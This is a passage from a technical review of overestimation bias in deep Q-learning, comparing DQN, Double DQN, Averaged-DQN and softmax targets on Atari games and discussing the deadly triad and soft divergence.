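| DQN | 47.5% | 122% |
| Double DQN with DQN's settings | 88.4% | 273% |
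| Double DQN with tuned settings | 116.7% | 475% |

DQN's median score fell to about half its value in the standard test, while Double DQN's fell by less than a quarter. Van Hasselt and colleagues concluded that Double DQN had learned something more general than fixed sequences of moves. The two tests also differ in length, so unfamiliar positions may not explain the whole drop for either algorithm.

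An earlier version of their paper lists the human-start scores game by game. Double DQN scored higher than DQN in 42 games and lower in seven, a much wider margin than the 30 to 18 of the standard test. The score rose from 125 with DQN to 5,285 with Double DQN in Asterix, and from 9,264 to 43,884 in Road Runner. In Wizard of Wor, Double DQN reached a normalised score of 9%, compared with 111% from the standard starts. Training was stable in that game, but the resulting policy could not cope with unfamiliar positions.

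The earlier version gives the medians as 56.6% and 86.8%, partly because it normalised the human-start results with random-play scores from the standard test. It also gives Double DQN a mean of 883%, of which Video Pinball contributes 656 percentage points. From the human starts in that game, the human tester scored 15,641 and random play scored 20,452, so a normalised score is meaningless for that game. This is a reason to be cautious about averages. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, still reports that Double DQN achieved about twice DQN's average score, or four times with tuning. Those ratios match the published human-start means, but the medians are only 1.9 and 2.5 times DQN's.

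For the tuned version, van Hasselt and colleagues increased the interval between copies of the target network from 10,000 to 30,000 frames. They expected less frequent copying to reduce overestimation further, because Double DQN behaves like ordinary Q-learning just after each copy. They also lowered the share of random moves from 10% to 1% in training and to 0.1% in testing, and used a single bias term for all actions in the network's last layer. They found that each change helped, although less exploration in training seemed to hurt in Tennis.

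"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" does not report DQN's scores with the same adjustments, so DQN's 47.5% is not a fair baseline for the tuned Double DQN's 116.7%. Part of that gain could come from fewer random moves, which might have helped DQN too. Updating the target network less often also makes the targets change more slowly, which could improve learning even if it had no effect on the maximisation bias. Double DQN's untuned score of 88.4% is therefore the better figure for judging the new target.

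### Did overestimation cause the instability?

Double DQN was much more stable than DQN in Asterix and Wizard of Wor, although both algorithms combine bootstrapping, off-policy data and a function approximator. Researchers had known since the 1990s that this combination can make learning unstable. Van Hasselt and colleagues rejected it as the explanation for DQN's trouble, since Double DQN's stability suggested to them that "the cause for these instabilities is in fact Q-learning's overoptimism".

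The comparison rules out the simplest form of the rival explanation. If those three ingredients were enough to destabilise learning in Asterix, Double DQN should have been unstable too. Something about how DQN chooses the action in its target must also have contributed.

But this does not mean that the maximisation bias caused the original error. A network generalises, so raising the estimate for one state also raises it for similar states, including some that soon follow it. At the next copy, those higher estimates enter the targets and can push the first estimate up again. Suppose this loop turns an excess of 1 in the target network's values into an excess of 1.02 by the next copy. The excess then doubles every 35 copies, or about every 1.4 million frames. If Double DQN's choice of action removes just 3% of the excess in each round, the factor falls from 1.02 to 0.99 and the excess shrinks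 towards zero. In this example, the new target would stabilise learning even if the original error did not come from the maximum.

The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that Double DQN's target can prevent the instability than that overestimation is the root cause. This distinction matters for predicting whether another method of lowering the estimates would work equally well, though it hardly matters to someone who only wants a better Atari agent.

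### What the timing can establish

Van Hasselt and colleagues also point out that the scores drop when the overestimation begins. An alternative explanation is that the policy got worse first, which alone would widen the gap between estimates and returns. But the estimates rose in these two games, and worse play would not explain that unless it also affected how the network learned.

Poor play could have raised the value estimates by changing the training data. An agent that begins to play badly may stop reaching the later parts of a game, and its replay buffer then gradually loses the transitions from those parts. The network keeps changing as it trains on other states, so its estimates for the missing states can drift with no new experience to correct them. If they drift upwards, bootstrapping can carry the excess back to states that the agent still visits.

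The graphs are too coarse to show whether the policy deteriorated or the value estimates rose first. DQN is evaluated every million steps, and in that time it makes 250,000 updates and replaces everything in its replay buffer. A policy could deteriorate, change the data and drive up the estimates between two evaluations.

The final scores have a similar problem. Each agent gathered its own data, so once DQN and Double DQN began to play differently, they also learned from different experience. Some of Double DQN's advantage may come from better data, even if the overestimation bias caused the first difference between them.

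### Other effects of the new target

Van Hasselt and colleagues changed only one expression in DQN, but the change could affect learning in several ways. Double DQN's greater stability is unlikely to come from steadier targets, because its targets are less steady than DQN's in one respect. DQN's target for a stored transition stays fixed until the online network's weights are next copied to the target network, whereas Double DQN's can change after any update, because the online network may start to prefer a different action. This favours lower value estimates as the explanation for the greater stability.

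However, lower value estimates are not always more accurate. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) compared estimates with optimal values in several environments where those values were known from a hand-designed policy. DQN frequently overestimated them, while Double DQN consistently underestimated them before converging to the correct values. The study also used an automated search to find new algorithms. One of these, DQNReg, improved performance even though its estimates stayed well below the optimal values and never converged to them. Some of Double DQN's success may therefore come from underestimation. An agent that undervalues actions it knows little about can avoid serious mistakes, even if its estimates are no more accurate than DQN's.

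Nair and colleagues improved on some of DQN's low scores without changing how the target picks an action. Their system, Gorila, trained DQN with 100 copies of the agent playing in parallel and kept the ordinary maximum in the target. In the standard test it scored 651% in Road Runner, 257% in Double Dunk and 314% in Wizard of Wor, compared with 617%, 397% and 111% for Double DQN. Gorila also used a different optimiser and discarded unusually large errors, among other changes, so it is unclear from these scores what had held DQN back. Gorila might also have reduced the overestimation in some other way, but this can't be checked because Nair and colleagues published no value estimates.

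In Asterix, Gorila scored 75%, hardly more than DQN's 70%, while Double DQN reached 180%. Because Gorila's additional data and computing power barely helped, Asterix is stronger evidence than Road Runner or Wizard of Wor that overestimation bias hurt DQN's performance.

The choice of optimiser matters even on a single machine. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) compared two optimisers and two loss functions for DQN on 60 Atari games. Adam with a squared-error loss performed best, ahead of the standard pairing of RMSProp with the Huber loss, which limits the influence of large errors. Van Hasselt and colleagues kept DQN's settings fixed for a controlled comparison, so their experiment does not show how much Double DQN would have helped an agent with a better optimiser.

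### When the estimates are already low

If Double DQN's target works by countering overestimation, it should help less when the agent does not overestimate. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) provide a partial test of this in *Rainbow*. They combined DQN with six improvements, including Double DQN's way of choosing actions, and then removed each in turn. Removing the Double DQN component barely changed the median score across 57 games, though it raised scores in some games and lowered them in others.

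This may be because Rainbow, unlike DQN, estimates a probability distribution over returns instead of a single average, and that distribution covers only returns between −10 and 10. Hessel and colleagues found that many actual returns were above 10, so the agent was underestimating them. They suggested that this limit counteracts the maximisation bias, and that the Double DQN component might matter more with a wider range.

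The result fits the view that the Double DQN target helps mainly by reducing overestimation. But Rainbow also sums three steps of real rewards before it bootstraps, which reduces the weight of the maximum in its targets. It explores differently and replays some transitions more often than others. Any of these differences could have made the Double DQN component redundant.

Van Hasselt and colleagues could have strengthened their case by publishing how much DQN overestimated in each of the 49 games. Readers could then have checked whether the games with the largest reduction in bias also had the largest gains in score. The existing results suggest a loose relationship at best, because DQN overestimated in every game, yet Double DQN scored lower in 18 of them.

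Connecting the bias to bad play would still take more than averages. For Asterix, one would need to find states where DQN switched from a better action to a worse one and check that it had overestimated the worse action by more.

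## Averaged-DQN and the softmax operator as other ways to lower the values

If high estimates made DQN collapse in Asterix, then lowering them by a method other than Double DQN should also prevent the collapse. Anschel and colleagues averaged the estimates of several past networks before taking the maximum. Song, Parr and Carin (2019), in *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator*, replaced the maximum with a weighted average over the actions. Both methods prevented the collapse, but they also changed how the agent learns in other ways.

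### Three parts of the error

Anschel and colleagues treat DQN's training as a series of rounds, each of which ends when the algorithm copies the online network to the target network. In round $i$, the algorithm fits the weights $\theta_i$ to targets that come from the previous network. The average target for a state and action, over the transitions in the replay buffer, is

$$y_i(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta_{i-1})\big].$$

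They compare this with the target that would have resulted if the previous network had matched its own targets perfectly:

$$\hat y_i(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} y_{i-1}(s',a')\big].$$

The error relative to the optimal value then splits into three parts:

$$Q(s,a;\theta_i) - Q^* = \underbrace{Q(s,a;\theta_i) - y_i}_{\text{target approximation error}} + \underbrace{y_i - \hat y_i}_{\text{overestimation error}} + \underbrace{\hat y_i - Q^*}_{\text{optimality difference}}$$

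Suppose an action earns no reward and leads to a state with two actions, both of which had a target of 10 in the previous round. The previous network fitted them as 10.4 and 9.7. With a discount factor of 0.99, the new target is 0.99 × 10.4 = 10.296. A perfect fit would have given 9.9, so the overestimation error is 0.396. If the new network outputs 10.1 and the optimal value is 9.5, the target approximation error is −0.196 and the optimality difference is 0.4. The three terms add up to the total error of 0.6.

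Target approximation error can arise because training stops short of the best weights, the network cannot represent the targets, or the buffer lacks the relevant transitions. The error can be positive or negative, and it can temporarily make a worse action look best. Anschel and colleagues suspected that it caused DQN's sudden drops in Breakout. Taking the maximum turns these errors into overestimation, which they expected to be larger at the start of long trajectories and where actions have similar values.

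The overestimation term in this split contains only the excess from the latest round. Any excess from earlier rounds is already part of $y_{i-1}$, so it counts towards the optimality difference. The three terms alone therefore don't show how much of the total error came from the maximum.

### Averaging the last K networks

Averaged-DQN keeps the last $K$ target networks and uses their average:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q(s',a';\theta_{i-k}).$$

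With $K = 1$, Averaged-DQN is the same as DQN. A larger $K$ requires evaluating more networks for each target, but no additional weight updates. Anschel and colleagues also tried giving recent networks more weight, but this did not improve performance.

Averaging lowers the target when the networks give their highest estimates to different actions. If one network estimates the values of two actions as 6 and 5, and another estimates them as 5 and 6, each network's maximum is 6, but the highest average is 5.5. If both networks give the same action their highest estimate, the maximum of the averages equals the average of the maxima, so averaging does not lower the target.

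To calculate how much averaging reduces random error, Anschel and colleagues used a chain of $M$ states. The agent can only move along the chain to the end, and every reward is zero. Each time the algorithm fits a network, it adds an independent error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ to each state's value. Under DQN, the estimate for the first state collects the errors from the whole chain, so its variance is

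$$\sigma^2\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\gamma^{2m}.$$

For a chain of 100 states with $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 43.5 times the variance of a single fit.

With $K = 2$, the estimate for the first state is the average of two networks, so the variance from that state's own errors halves. Errors from the second state pass through two averages. Three successive errors then enter with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, and their combined variance is 1/16 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 0.375 of the original. Errors from further along the chain pass through even more averages. In general, the variance is

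$$\sigma^2\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}D_{K,m}\,\gamma^{2m},$$

where $D_{K,0} = 1/K$ and every later $D_{K,m}$ is smaller. The total is therefore at least $K$ times lower than DQN's. For long chains it is much lower still: with 100 states and $K = 10$, the reduction is about fortyfold.

Anschel and colleagues compared Averaged-DQN with Ensemble-DQN, which trains $K$ networks in parallel and averages their value estimates. On a chain of states, Ensemble-DQN reduces the variance by a factor of exactly $K$, but training $K$ networks takes more computation.

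The proof assumes that errors in successive networks are uncorrelated, which is doubtful for DQN because each network starts from the previous one's weights and the agent replaces only 1% of the buffer between copies. If any two networks' errors had a correlation of 0.9, averaging ten networks would reduce the variance of a single state's error by only 9%. The proof also fixes the policy, which removes the maximum, so it does not directly establish anything about bias. However, the maximisation bias grows with the typical size of the errors. Cutting their variance to a tenth would cut their typical size, and so the bias, to about a third.

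Anschel and colleagues also measured overestimation more directly, in a gridworld with known optimal values. The agent had to cross a 20-by-20 grid to earn a reward of 1. Over 40 runs, raising $K$ from 1 to 5, 10 and 20 reduced the eventual overestimation. In a second comparison, over 20 runs, Ensemble-DQN overestimated far more than Averaged-DQN. The replay buffer contained every possible state and action, so the agent's choices could not change its training data, and better data cannot explain the lower estimates. The paper does not report how well the gridworld agents played, so this test does not show whether lower estimates led to better policies.

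### Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix

On Atari, Anschel and colleagues trained each version seven times for 120 million frames, with the settings of the 2015 DQN. Every two million frames they tested the agent for 500,000 frames with 5% random moves. These are the average scores at the end of training, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets:

| Game | Random | DQN | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 15 | Human |
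|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 245 (125) | 382 (20) | 382 (24) | – | 31.8 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 3,775 (1,576) | 5,740 (665) | 9,962 (1,947) | 10,475 (2,927) | 20,182 |
| Asterix | 210 | 195.6 (80) | 6,960 (999) | 8,008 (244) | 8,364.9 (619) | 8,503 |

In Asterix, DQN ended slightly below random play. The collapse affected every run, because with seven runs, an average of 195.6 and a standard deviation of 80, no single run can have scored above 400. Averaging five networks prevented the collapse, and with 15 the agent nearly matched the human tester.

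In Breakout, DQN's score instead dropped suddenly but briefly, so its seven runs ended at very different levels. Averaging removed most of this variation. The brief drops look more like the result of random error in the network than of a lasting bias. Double DQN scored slightly lower than DQN in Breakout in the 2015 comparison, which also suggests that Averaged-DQN's gain came from something besides a less biased target.

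Seaquest scores rose with $K$, although the difference between 10 and 15 networks is well within the variation between runs. Anschel and colleagues wrote that averaging more networks reduced this variation in all three games, but in Seaquest the standard deviation rose from 665 with five networks to 2,927 with 15, which is higher than DQN's. As a percentage of the average score, the standard deviation with 15 networks was still lower than DQN's, at 28% compared with 42%.

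The average value estimates fell as $K$ increased in all three games. Anschel and colleagues did not plot the actual returns, but the scores rose while the estimates fell, so the gap between estimates and returns almost certainly narrowed. They took the Asterix result as evidence that the variance of the target approximation error is the main cause of DQN's overestimation. The experiment does not show this, because they did not measure this variance on Atari, and averaging can lower the estimates even when it removes little random error.

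### Why the published Asterix scores differ so much

DQN's published score of 6,012 on Asterix is about 31 times the score that Anschel and colleagues found. DeepMind reported the score of the best policy from its run, whereas Anschel and colleagues scored the agent at the end of training, after its performance had collapsed.

*State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which Anschel and colleagues cite on this point, gives an example of the instability that best-policy scores can hide. In the game Up 'n Down, many of the 24 runs of a simpler, linear agent improved steadily and then collapsed without recovering, and most runs had at some point scored far above the average final result. The agent learned with Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the agent actually takes next. That action was the highest-valued one about 99%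 of the time, so these collapses do not show that an agent can fail in this way without the maximisation bias.

The choice between best and final policy also affects Double DQN's scores. In Asterix, van Hasselt and colleagues reported 15,150 for the best policy, while Song and colleagues got 5,524 by averaging scores over the end of training. Double DQN scored 2.5 times as high as DQN when the best policies were compared, but 28 times as high in Song and colleagues' experiment, where DQN averaged 197 over five runs. That DQN average closely matches the collapse that Anschel and colleagues saw.

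However, Machado and colleagues did not see DQN collapse to the level of random play. Over five runs, its average Asterix score was 3,423 at 100 million frames and 2,867 at 200 million. The standard deviation rose from 214 to 1,355 over the same period, so some runs had probably begun to fail. Their version of the task differed in that it had sticky actions, each action lasted five frames instead of four, the agent made only 1% of its moves at random, it could use all 18 joystick actions, and training episodes did not end when it lost a life. Sticky actions alone seem unlikely to explain the different result, because at 50 million frames DQN scored 3,123 with them and 3,501 without.

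Machado and colleagues' DQN used the same maximum in its target, so the maximum alone does not guarantee a collapse by 200 million frames. Something else in the setup must determine whether the bias stays tolerable or grows out of control.

### A lasting shortfall or divergence?

Anschel and colleagues named Asterix as an example of overestimation leading to "asymptotically sub-optimal policies", and later in their paper described the same result as "divergence". Van Hasselt and colleagues had only called DQN "highly unstable" on this game.

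A settled bias and divergence are different kinds of failure. In Thrun and Schwartz's analysis, the errors have a fixed size, so the overestimation levels off and the agent can settle on a wrong choice. This should produce flat curves, with estimates that are too high and a score that is too low. If the estimates diverge, they keep growing, the agent need not settle on any policy, and the score may keep falling. In Asterix, DQN's score plateaued early and then declined to the level of random play, which looks more like divergence, or at least soft divergence.

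A method has to change the relative values of the actions to correct a settled bias, but lower targets can stop runaway growth whatever its cause. If a method prevents the collapse in Asterix, that is therefore weaker evidence about the source of the error than the same improvement would be in a game where DQN's value estimates had settled.

*On the Reduction of Variance and Overestimation of Deep Q-Learning* (Sabry and Khalifa, 2019) repeated the phrase almost word for word without new Atari evidence. Its tests used a small gridworld and CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

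### Softening the maximum

Song and colleagues kept DQN's single target network but changed how the target combines its estimates. Their target is

$$r + \gamma\sum_{a'} w(a')\,Q(s',a';\theta^-), \qquad w(a') = \frac{e^{\tau Q(s',a';\theta^-)}}{\sum_b e^{\tau Q(s',b;\theta^-)}}.$$

The weights $w$ add up to 1 and are larger for actions with higher estimates. The parameter $\tau$ controls how much larger. At $\tau = 0$ the target uses the plain average over all actions, and as $\tau$ grows the weighted average approaches the maximum. In the earlier example with three actions, where DQN's target was 7.14 and Double DQN's was 6.74, the softmax target is 7.09 with $\tau = 5$ and 6.82 with $\tau = 1$.

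For a given set of estimates $x_a$, lowering $\tau$ can never raise the target, because the derivative of the weighted average is a variance:

$$\frac{d}{d\tau}\sum_a w_a x_a = \sum_a w_a x_a^2 - \Big(\sum_a w_a x_a\Big)^2 \ge 0.$$

The softmax operator lowers the target whether or not it was too high. If the network correctly estimated the values of two actions as 1 and 0, softmax with $\tau = 1$ would value the state at 0.73, although the agent could get 1 by choosing the better action. Researchers had generally avoided the softmax target for this reason and because repeated updates with it may not converge.

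Song and colleagues proved a limit on how far below the optimal values the estimates can end up when they are stored in a table and the transition probabilities are known. This limit is too loose to be informative for Atari, so the case for the method rests on its game scores. With 18 actions, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\tau = 5$, the limit allows a shortfall of about 2,250, although no true value can exceed 100.

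They trained four algorithms on six games with five random seeds each. The agents explored as in DQN, so softmax affected only the target. For each game they tried $\tau$ = 1, 5 and 10 and reported the best result.

| Game | DQN | Double DQN | Softmax DQN | Softmax Double DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 197 | 5,524 | 8,868 | 10,266 |
| Seaquest | 4,090 | 5,695 | 8,067 | 6,254 |
| Breakout | 255 | 285 | 346 | 351 |
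| Q*bert | 8,332 | 10,578 | 11,307 | 12,069 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,369 | 2,294 | 2,857 | 2,566 |
| Crazy Climber | 90,923 | 96,373 | 106,422 | 111,111 |

Softmax DQN scored higher than both DQN and Double DQN in every game. Picking the best of three settings gave it an advantage, which could explain part of the smaller gains, such as the one in Ms. Pac-Man, but it could not explain the difference in Asterix. Mellowmax, another softened version of the maximum, scored even higher there, at 11,204.

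The results for different values of $\tau$ are more informative, because they show what happens as the estimates fall further. These are the scores for softmax Double DQN, where the last column is ordinary Double DQN:

| Game | τ = 1 | τ = 5 | τ = 10 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 3,477 | 10,266 | 6,588 | 5,524 |
| Seaquest | 272 | 2,701 | 6,254 | 5,695 |

Lower values of $\tau$ gave lower estimates, but the lowest setting gave the worst score in both games, and in Seaquest it left the agent barely able to play. Lowering the estimates helps only up to a point, and that point differs between games. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) likewise concluded in *Maxmin Q-learning* that the effect of overestimation on learning depends on the environment, so they proposed a method with an adjustable bias.

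### Exploding gradients

Song and colleagues also proposed a way for high estimates to damage the policy without first favouring one action over another. DQN adjusts its weights using the gradient

$$\big(Q(s,a;\theta) - \text{target}\big)\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a;\theta).$$

They argued that overestimation can make the second factor very large, which makes the updates large and erratic. Because the network shares its weights across states, an erratic update can disturb estimates throughout the game.

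To check this, they measured the size of the gradient in the network's last layer, averaged over 50 inputs. The softmax versions had smaller and less variable gradients than their counterparts that used a maximum. In Asterix, DQN's gradient eventually exploded, but the other three algorithms' gradients did not.

This could explain why DQN fell to the level of random play. Huge, erratic weight updates could erase almost everything a network had learned, whereas a modest bias should mainly affect choices between actions of similar value and leave the agent able to avoid obvious mistakes.

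The measurement doesn't establish whether overestimation came first. The last layer calculates each action value as $w_a \cdot h + b_a$, where $h$ is the previous layer's output, and the gradient with respect to $w_a$ is the prediction error multiplied by $h$. If the values grow because $h$ grows, the gradient grows too, whatever the underlying cause. Large gradients could also come first and cause the errors that the maximum then selects. In Song and colleagues' account, overestimation comes first, but they did not test this order, for example by limiting the gradients while leaving DQN's target unchanged.

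### Do these methods isolate the bias?

Double DQN, Averaged-DQN and softmax DQN all avoid the collapse in Asterix, but their side effects differ. For example, softmax does not average networks, and Double DQN does not make the target change more slowly. It is unlikely that a different side effect prevented the collapse each time. All three methods tend to lower the value of the next state in the target, which is the most likely reason they all succeed in this game. As with Double DQN alone, though, their success does not show that the maximum was the original cause.

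The side effects matter more for the size of the gains, especially in the other games. Averaging makes the targets change more slowly, because each copy replaces only one of the $K$ networks. DQN's target network is on average about 5,000 steps old, while the networks in a 15-network average are about 75,000 steps old. Anschel and colleagues did not report a comparison with a DQN that copied its weights every 150,000 steps, which would have targets of the same average age without averaging. Even that comparison would not completely separate the effect of slower targets from that of reduced overestimation, because an ordinary target network already reduces overestimation, as Döring and colleagues point out.

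Averaging also steadies the agent's play directly. After training, the agent chooses actions using the average of the value estimates from its last $K$ networks, so one bad network has little influence. This matters most in states where successive networks rank different actions highest, which later researchers called "policy churn". Some of the improvement in Breakout could come from this effect alone. One could test this by training an ordinary DQN and averaging the estimates of its last few networks only during evaluation.

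More recent results suggest that averaging can help even before training has run long enough for a late collapse. MeanQ, a method from 2022, averages several networks that learn simultaneously from a shared replay buffer. According to *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), it outperformed DQN and Rainbow on Atari 100K, a benchmark that allows only 100,000 steps of play per game, or about 400,000 frames. DQN's decline in Asterix began after about 20 million frames, so MeanQ's advantage must come from faster or more reliable early learning, which may or may not involve less overestimation.

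Softmax has a different complication, because it changes what the values mean. Its target is calculated as if the agent will sometimes choose a worse action in the next state, which lowers the value of states where a single mistake does a lot of harm. An agent that learns to avoid such states may do better in a test with 5% random moves, even if DQN's estimates were unbiased. Testing the same agents with few or no random moves would show how much of the gain depends on avoiding those states.

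Less variation between runs does not necessarily mean better play. Sabry and Khalifa tried to stabilize DQN with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. In CartPole, one form of dropout cut the standard deviation of the score from 55 to 28, but it also cut the average score from 108 to 51.

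## Separating value bias from unstable targets in 57 games

Lower targets can stop runaway estimates whatever their cause, so to measure how much the maximum contributes, researchers have to vary it separately from other sources of instability. Van Hasselt and colleagues attempted this across 57 Atari games in their 2018 study of the "deadly triad". They trained agents with and without a target network, and with and without separating the choice of an action from its valuation. They then counted how often the estimates exceeded 100, the highest return possible with clipped rewards.

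### How values can grow without a maximum

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto use the term "deadly triad" for the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning (learning from other policies' data). DQN uses all three, and together they can make value estimates diverge.

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published a very small example of the problem in 1997. It has two states and no actions to choose between. Every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The approximator has a single weight $w$ and estimates the first state's value as $w$ and the second's as $2w$. The first state always leads to the second, so an update to the first state changes $w$ in proportion to

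$$\gamma \cdot 2w - w = (2\gamma - 1)\,w.$$

If $\gamma$ is above one half, this pushes $w$ away from zero. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies $w$ by 1.098, so an initial error of 1 grows to about 11,500 after 100 updates. Each update moves the first estimate toward 0.99 times the second, but the shared weight moves the second estimate twice as far. Maximisation bias can't cause this growth, because the update doesn't take a maximum.

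Updates to the second state can stop $w$ from growing if they happen often enough. Suppose the second state leads back to itself 90% of the time and otherwise ends the episode. Its average target is then 0.99 × 0.9 × 2$w$ = 1.782$w$, which is below its estimate of 2$w$, so updating it moves $w$ towards zero on average. Per unit of step size, the average move is 0.436$w$, while an update to the first state moves $w$ away from zero by 0.98$w$. An agent that learns from each step as it happens updates the second state ten times on average for every update to the first, so $w$ shrinks to zero. If the algorithm instead samples the two states equally often, which makes the data off-policy, the updates to the first state outweigh those to the second and $w$ diverges.

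Removing function approximation or bootstrapping also solves the problem. With a table, an update to the first state would not change the second, and with complete returns in place of bootstrapping, every target would be zero. The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* summarize this as "Any two are OK, but not all three". This rule works well for linear approximators like the one in the example, but neural networks are less predictable. According to *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, bootstrapping methods are notoriously unstable with either off-policy data or a nonlinear approximator.

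A target network only slows the divergence in this example, as van Hasselt and colleagues note. If the first state's estimate fully catches up with its target before each copy, $w$ grows by a factor of 1.98 per copy. Making the function more flexible with a second weight $u$ does help. The estimates become $w(1+u)$ and $w(2+u)$, and in their simulation the values seemed to diverge at first but then recovered and converged to zero.

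### Four targets from two networks

To bootstrap, an algorithm has to choose an action in the next state and put a value on it. Either the online network $q$ or the target network $q'$ can do each job, which gives four possible targets:

| | Same network chooses the action | Other network chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Online network gives the value** | Q-learning: $q(s', \arg\max_a q(s',a))$ | Inverse double Q-learning: $q(s', \arg\max_a q'(s',a))$ |
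| **Target network gives the value** | Target Q-learning: $q'(s', \arg\max_a q'(s',a))$ | Double Q-learning: $q'(s', \arg\max_a q(s',a))$ |

DQN uses target Q-learning, and Double DQN uses double Q-learning. In the earlier three-action example, the online network estimated "left", "right" and "fire" at 5.4, 5.7 and 6.0, and the target network estimated them at 5.0, 6.2 and 5.8. Q-learning would value the next state at 6.0, target Q-learning at 6.2, double Q-learning at 5.8 and inverse double Q-learning at 5.7.

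Unlike plain Q-learning, double Q-learning separates choosing an action from valuing it, and it takes its values from a network that stays fixed between copies. Van Hasselt and colleagues devised inverse double Q-learning to keep the separation without the fixed values. It chooses actions with the older network but values them with the online network, so an update that raises the value of one state can immediately raise the targets of others, as in plain Q-learning. If inverse double Q-learning is more stable than Q-learning, fixed values cannot be the reason.

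Such a result would also show that Atari differs from the two-state example, where each state has only one action and inverse double Q-learning is therefore identical to Q-learning. Separating the choice of action from its evaluation can help only if the maximum contributes to the instability.

The maximum can contribute to overestimation without creating the initial error, because it could also amplify errors from generalisation, as it may have done in Asterix. Inverse double Q-learning can separate the effect of the maximum from that of frozen values, but it can't distinguish between the maximum creating errors and amplifying them.

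### How often the estimates became impossible

Van Hasselt and colleagues combined the four targets with three return lengths, four network sizes and seven ways of sampling from the replay buffer, for a total of 336 settings. They ran each setting three times on each of 57 games, or 57,456 runs. Each run lasted about 20 million frames, a tenth of the usual length, and took a few days on a single processor core.

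The researchers tracked the largest absolute action-value estimate during each run. No run diverged to numbers too large for the computer to represent, but soft divergence was common. The estimates often shot up to more than a million and then typically fell back below 100, much as they did in the two-state example with the extra weight.

Hessel (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture by one of the study's authors, listed the rate of soft divergence for each target:

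| | Same network chooses | Other network chooses |
|---|---|---|
| **Online network gives the value** | 61% | 33% |
| **Target network gives the value** | 14% | 10% |

Without a target network, separating the choice from the valuation nearly halved the rate, so the maximum contributes to the instability. But adding a target network while keeping the maximum reduced the rate much further, to 14%. This result is hard to reconcile with the stronger 2015 claim that overoptimism, rather than the triad, caused the instabilities. Van Hasselt and colleagues concluded in 2018 that the two interact.

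The bottom row is the most relevant to DQN, which already has a target network. In that row, separating action selection from evaluation lowered the rate of soft divergence by only four percentage points. If soft divergence were the main way overestimation harms DQN, Double DQN's target would help little in most games.

The four points may understate the benefit, though. The 2018 agents copied their weights to the target network every 2,500 steps, four times as often as the original DQN. More frequent copying keeps the two networks similar, which brings double Q-learning's target closer to DQN's. The comparison between the rows also doesn't fully separate overestimation from unstable targets, because a target network somewhat reduces overestimation too.

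A threshold of 100 also misses ordinary overestimation, yet a single estimate that passes it is enough to flag a run, even if the network recovers soon after. The rates therefore measure how often estimates pass the threshold at some point in a run. They are of little use for measuring the moderate, persistent bias that van Hasselt's earlier team found in all 49 of its games.

### Longer returns

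Changing the length of the return had an even larger effect than changing the target. An $n$-step target adds up $n$ real rewards before it uses an estimate:

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_n + \gamma^n v(s_n),$$

where $s_n$ is the state after $n$ steps and $v$ is its value under one of the four rules. DQN uses $n = 1$. With plain Q-learning, 94% of the one-step runs soft-diverged, compared with 21% of the ten-step runs. Each length made up a third of the settings, so the overall rate of 61% implies that about 68% of the three-step runs did too. The other three targets also became more stable with longer returns.

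The two-state example shows why this might help. If the second state still ends the episode 10% of the time and we update only the first state, the average target is 1.98$w$ with one step, 1.57$w$ with three and 0.70$w$ with ten. The ten-step target is below the current estimate of $w$, so the error shrinks. Ten steps are enough because most episodes end within them, and the target then contains no estimate.

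Longer returns also limit the maximisation bias. In Thrun and Schwartz's worst case, where each update adds an excess $c$ before discounting, the accumulated excess approaches $\gamma^n c/(1-\gamma^n)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is 99$c$ for one-step targets and about 9.5$c$ for ten-step targets. The improvement from 94% to 21% is therefore good evidence that bootstrapping is involved, but it can't show whether the errors being spread came from the maximum or from generalisation.

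A drawback of this remedy is that the $n$ rewards come from actions stored in the replay buffer, some random and many chosen by older policies. Hessel describes the result as a target for an agent that follows the data for $n$ steps and then acts greedily. If the old actions were worse than the current greedy ones, the target is too low for the greedy policy, which may offset some of the overestimation.

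### Uneven replay and larger networks

DQN draws transitions from its buffer uniformly. Prioritised replay draws each transition with a probability proportional to its error, meaning how far its estimate was from its target, raised to a power $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$ the sampling is uniform, and at $\alpha = 2$ a transition with ten times the error of another is drawn 100 times as often. Prioritising transitions this way moves the training data further from what the current policy would produce, so van Hasselt and colleagues used it to make learning more off-policy.

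Stronger prioritisation raised the rate of soft divergence from 52% to 77% for Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning. Giving over-sampled transitions less weight in the update made the estimates somewhat more stable, especially at high $\alpha$. Double Q-learning became less stable even though its target did not change, so the sampling must have an effect of its own. The 2% rate is also relevant to Double DQN, which samples uniformly, whereas the overall figures of 14% and 10% include many runs with much less uniform sampling than DQN uses.

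With Q-learning, soft divergence was more common in larger networks (67%) than in small ones (53%), while double Q-learning stayed at about 10% for all sizes. The Q-learning result surprised the researchers, who had expected larger networks to be more stable because a very flexible network can treat states almost as separately as a table does. The smallest network had 4 and 8 filters in its two convolutional layers and 64 hidden units, and the largest had eight times as many of each.

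This may be because a larger network can fit the noise in its targets more closely, which gives the maximum more errors to select from. That would explain why the rate stayed steady with double Q-learning, but the experiment did not measure these errors.

### Impossible values and good scores

For each setting, van Hasselt and colleagues compared the median of the largest estimates across the 57 games with the median human-normalised score. Settings whose estimates stayed below 100 scored well more often. One-step returns and strong prioritisation were associated with unrealistic values and poor play.

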